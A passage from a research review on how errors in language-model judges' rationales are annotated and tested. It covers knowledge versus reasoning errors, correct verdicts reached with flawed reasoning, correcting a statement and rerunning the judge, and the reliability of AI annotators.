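Separating knowledge errors from reasoning errors creates another difficulty. In *Cohort Discovery*, Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) surveyed studies in which language models matched patients to clinical trials. Several of these studies coded "lack of knowledge" and "incorrect reasoning" as independent types of error, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that the first often leads to the second. In the balance-sheet rationale, the false rule leads directly to the wrong conclusion. An annotator would record a knowledge error if they marked the rule, but a reasoning error if they marked the conclusion.

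Ghosh and colleagues propose classifying errors by where they occur. Their scheme places lack of knowledge under reasoning errors, next to failure to recall something the model has learned. An annotator can rarely tell these two apart, because both can lead a judge to write the same false rule.

The most detailed annotation schemes come from studies of ordinary model answers, not judges' rationales. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, annotated about 537 steps in 120 answers to questions on US civil procedure. The prompts supplied the relevant rules, so the models did not have to remember them. Annotators labelled errors in the premises as misinterpretation, irrelevance or factual hallucination, and then assessed the conclusion. Of the 70 wrong conclusions, 59 rested on a false premise and 11 on incomplete premises.

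About 88% of the premise errors were misinterpretations, a category that includes misunderstanding a rule, applying it incorrectly and leaving out part of the context. A high count therefore doesn't show whether the models needed a clearer statement of the law or more time to apply it.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, studied explanations of whether computer code had a security flaw. They derived 12 types of error, in four groups, from 400 explanations by ten models. One type, the "flawed premise", includes wrong assumptions about how a software interface behaves. A model might make such an assumption because it lacks a fact, but the scheme classes flawed premises as reasoning errors. Lu and colleagues also found that errors often occurred together. For example, a model might misread the order in which the code runs and then base a false claim about the cause of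 a flaw on that misreading.

When an answer fits several error categories, the rule for choosing one can determine the result. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to annotate 1,546 wrong answers to mathematics problems in 11 languages. About half fitted more than one category. The share of errors classed as noticing an important detail and then dropping or misusing it ranged from 26% to 76%, depending only on the order in which the program checked the categories.

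The table gives the agreement between human annotators in these studies.

| Study | Material | Categories | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 failures by judges | 7 | 0.957 |
| Lu and colleagues | 360 explanations of code | 12 | 0.85 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 10 legal answers | 3 for premises, 5 for conclusions | 0.819 |
| Le | 480 explanations of laws | 9 | 0.72 |
| Beesetty | 121 wrong mathematics answers | Yes or no for one error type | 0.659 |

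These figures aren't directly comparable. Mishra and colleagues' kappa is an average over three pairs of annotators, who all read answers from the same model. The studies also differ in how hard the errors are to classify. None of the figures measures whether supplying a fact would correct the errors labelled as missing knowledge.

### A missing phrase that the model restored

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) gave five models a task close to judging. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and used a program to make a false version of each by either deleting a phrase or replacing words with similar ones. The models, one of them tested with and without reasoning, then had to label each definition as correct or incorrect and explain why.

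The researchers annotated 200 explanations for each model, recording whether the verdict was right and whether the explanation was sound. They do not report agreement between annotators. The last column covers a sample of 50 false definitions that the model had accepted, and gives the percentage whose explanations showed some awareness of the flaw.

| Model | Accepted correct definitions | Rejected false definitions | Noticed the flaw but accepted |
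|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6 | 63.0 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 94.4 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2 | 96.1 | 22 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 89.6 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 92.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3 | 96.2 | 44 |

Most of the models rejected nearly all the false definitions, but also most of the correct ones. Of the sampled explanations in which GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected a correct definition, 62% were coherent but applied too strict a standard. The other models mostly justified such rejections with misreadings or invented faults.

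All the models accepted the same 69 false definitions, 62 of which were missing a phrase. In some other cases, a reasoning model included the missing phrase in its explanation but still accepted the definition. The standard defines demand paging as a technique that moves pages of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a program needs them. The false version left out "to main storage". Opus accepted it, though its explanation described pages being loaded into main memory. GPT-5.2 also accepted a false definition of standby redundancy, in which spare parts stay idle until the primary part fails. The false version did not mention the primary part, but GPT-5.2's explanation did.

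Ignorance can't explain these two mistakes, because both models stated the missing fact. Supplying it in the prompt would only repeat what they had written. Too little thinking is also a poor explanation, since both models had reasoning switched on, and reasoning made almost no difference to how many false definitions GPT-5.2 rejected. Ejaz and colleagues suggest that the models' background knowledge filled the gap and so hid it, much as a reader may not notice a missing word in a familiar sentence. A different procedure might help more than extra thinking, such as having the model write its own definition first and then list every difference between it and the one being judged.

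The models may also have applied a looser standard than the researchers did. The researchers' prompt used the word "correct" and didn't mention completeness, and a definition of demand paging that doesn't say where the pages go is arguably correct. This would fit Opus's tendency to notice a gap and accept the definition anyway. An experimenter could test this by telling the models how complete a definition has to be.

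Ejaz and colleagues also found 78 false definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one other model rejected. They take these as a sign that reasoning can do harm. But the other models had four chances to reject each definition and usually rejected about nine in ten, so some cases like these would occur even if reasoning had no effect.

An annotator could easily miss this kind of error in a judge's rationale. Opus's statement about main memory is true and relevant, and the mistake appears only when someone compares the statement with the definition Opus was assessing.

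### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Annotation can reveal the cause of a verdict only if the explanation reflects what produced the verdict. The prompt in the terminology study asked for the verdict first and then the explanation. A model writes its text in order, so the explanation can't have produced the verdict. The two reasoning models also reasoned before answering, but annotators read only the final explanations because companies usually hide or summarise this reasoning.

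Even reasoning written before the verdict may not determine it. The filler experiments by Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the content of reasoning can matter less than its length. A judge might similarly be swayed by a candidate's confident style while writing only about its arithmetic.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that judges can also reach a correct verdict through a faulty rationale. *R-Align* (2026) and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describe ways to train judges to avoid this. In *R-Align*, a judge receives a reward only if its verdict is correct and a second model approves its analysis.

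In code security, Lu and colleagues found that the model's explanation did not match the true cause for 30.3% of the correct verdicts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function unsafe but pointed to the wrong line, and described the line with the actual flaw as good practice.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning behind right and wrong verdicts. Six models looked for security flaws in code and recorded their reasoning in a fixed format that a mostly rule-based program could check. The program found errors in how the models tracked memory use in 39% of the records with right verdicts and 39% of those with wrong ones. The verdict conflicted with the recorded analysis in 64% of the records with right verdicts and 59% of those with wrong ones. The two groups differed by at most 5 percentage points on each of the six checks.

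If errors are equally common in both groups, finding one in the rationale for a wrong verdict is poor evidence that it caused the verdict. But Hu and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the reasoning had no influence. In a preliminary audit of four models, only 46% to 60% of verdicts were right, and guessing would get half right. A model that reasons badly about such a hard task will often be right by luck, even if its reasoning fully determines its verdict. The result might differ for a judge that is usually right.

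Annotators should therefore also read a sample of rationales for right verdicts, without knowing which verdicts were right. Suppose they find a false accounting rule in 40% of the rationales for wrong verdicts and 30% of those for right ones. The false rule may still cause some errors, but these figures don't show that "40% of errors came from missing knowledge", because the judge often wrote a false rule and still gave the right verdict.

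### Correcting a statement and rerunning the judge

The best answer to these doubts is to test the marked error directly. The experimenter corrects the faulty statement, deletes everything after it, and has the judge continue. If the verdict usually changes, the statement influenced it. The machine translation study described earlier used a similar check on single steps of reasoning.

For the balance-sheet rationale, the experimenter would replace the false rule with the true one. The twelve-month rationale has no false statement to correct, so the experimenter would add a sentence before the verdict: "Next, check how many months of the lease fall in the year." This points to the missing step but leaves the judge to count the months, whereas "nine months fall in the year" would give it the count.

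As in the tests with altered facts, the experiment also needs harmless edits for comparison. For the balance-sheet rationale, this could be the false rule in different words. For the twelve-month rationale, it could be an instruction to check that the payments add up to $21,000. These invented percentages show how often the judge might then reject each answer:

| Edit to the rationale | Balance-sheet answer | Twelve-month answer |
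|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 |
| Harmless edit | 13 | 17 |
| Correction | 78 | 84 |

The judge is right more often after the corrections than after the harmless edits, by 65 percentage points for the balance-sheet answer and 67 for the twelve-month answer. The passages the annotator marked therefore affect the verdict. The experimenter could also insert the false rule into rationales that led to right verdicts and see whether the judge then goes wrong.

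This still doesn't separate missing knowledge from a recall failure, because the correction supplies the true rule. To tell them apart, the experimenter could cut the rationale just before the false rule and let the judge think for longer. If the judge then often writes the true rule by itself, it had probably stored the rule or could work it out. If it never does, missing knowledge becomes more likely, and a closed-book probe could add evidence.

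If correcting the marked statement doesn't change the verdict, the statement may not have influenced it, but the judge may also have ignored the correction or made another mistake after it. The experimenter should therefore read what the judge writes next. If a company hides the judge's reasoning, asking the judge to reason visibly may produce a different verdict from the one under study.

### When the annotator is also an AI model

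Researchers often use an AI model to annotate larger samples because human annotation is slow. Mishra and colleagues' annotators needed 30 to 60 minutes for each legal answer. In *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to assign causes to the errors it finds in other models' answers, using 6 broad categories and 15 narrower ones.

AI annotators can agree fairly well with people. In Lu and colleagues' study, GPT-5's error labels agreed with the experts' labels with a kappa of 0.72. In the legal study, a system built on GPT-4o found 84% to 91% of the faulty premises, depending on which model wrote the answers. But when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash and kept the same prompts, the system recognised only about 21% of the sound steps as sound, so it would have greatly overcounted errors.

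AI annotators also have trouble with errors that leave little trace. The GPT-4o system could not detect when a correct conclusion rested on incomplete premises. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of compressed models, two human annotators had a kappa of 0.906, while two AI annotators agreed on 71.3% of a separate sample of 600 answers. The AI annotators' agreement was 0% for the category in which one early error spreads unnoticed through the later steps. Relying on an AI annotator to mark the first error that matters is therefore risky.

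The choice of annotator can also change the number of errors found. When Hu and colleagues asked three models to list any errors in the same 3,000 records, DeepSeek-V3 reported about twice as many as either GPT-4.1 or Mistral Large. It reported about seven times as many unsupported assumptions as GPT-4.1.

An annotator with the same gaps in knowledge as the judge is especially misleading. If neither model has learned about the lease exemption, the annotator will mark "companies must put every lease on the balance sheet" as true. It may then find no error, or blame some harmless later step. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an outdated code comment led a model to conclude wrongly that a function freed some memory, and the comment misled the AI annotator too. Using a different model as annotator may not be enough, because the two may have learned from similar text. Giving the annotator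 the relevant accounting rules is safer. Li and colleagues went further and told their AI annotator which error they had planted, but nobody has that information for ordinary mistakes.

Some disagreement between AI and human annotators arises because they receive different instructions. In Beesetty's study, native speakers and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed almost perfectly on whether the mathematics answers were right (kappa 0.932), but kappa was only 0.093 on whether a model had noticed a detail and then dropped it. Beesetty then gave Claude the same instructions as the human annotators. On the 106 answers that Claude and both human annotators could classify, Claude's kappa with one of the humans rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the humans' agreement with each other.

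The remaining disagreements can reveal faults in the test. Two of Beesetty's problems asked what share of some puppies had spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the fact that one owner's puppies were spotted, so the translated text of one problem supported an answer of 11%, while the reference answer was 89%. Given the faulty translation and the reference answer, Claude labeled 27 of 32 cases as ones where the model had noticed a detail and dropped it. The two human annotators, who had the same material, used that label in only 4 and 8 cases. Beesetty found the fault by reading the problems on which Claude and the humans disagreed most.
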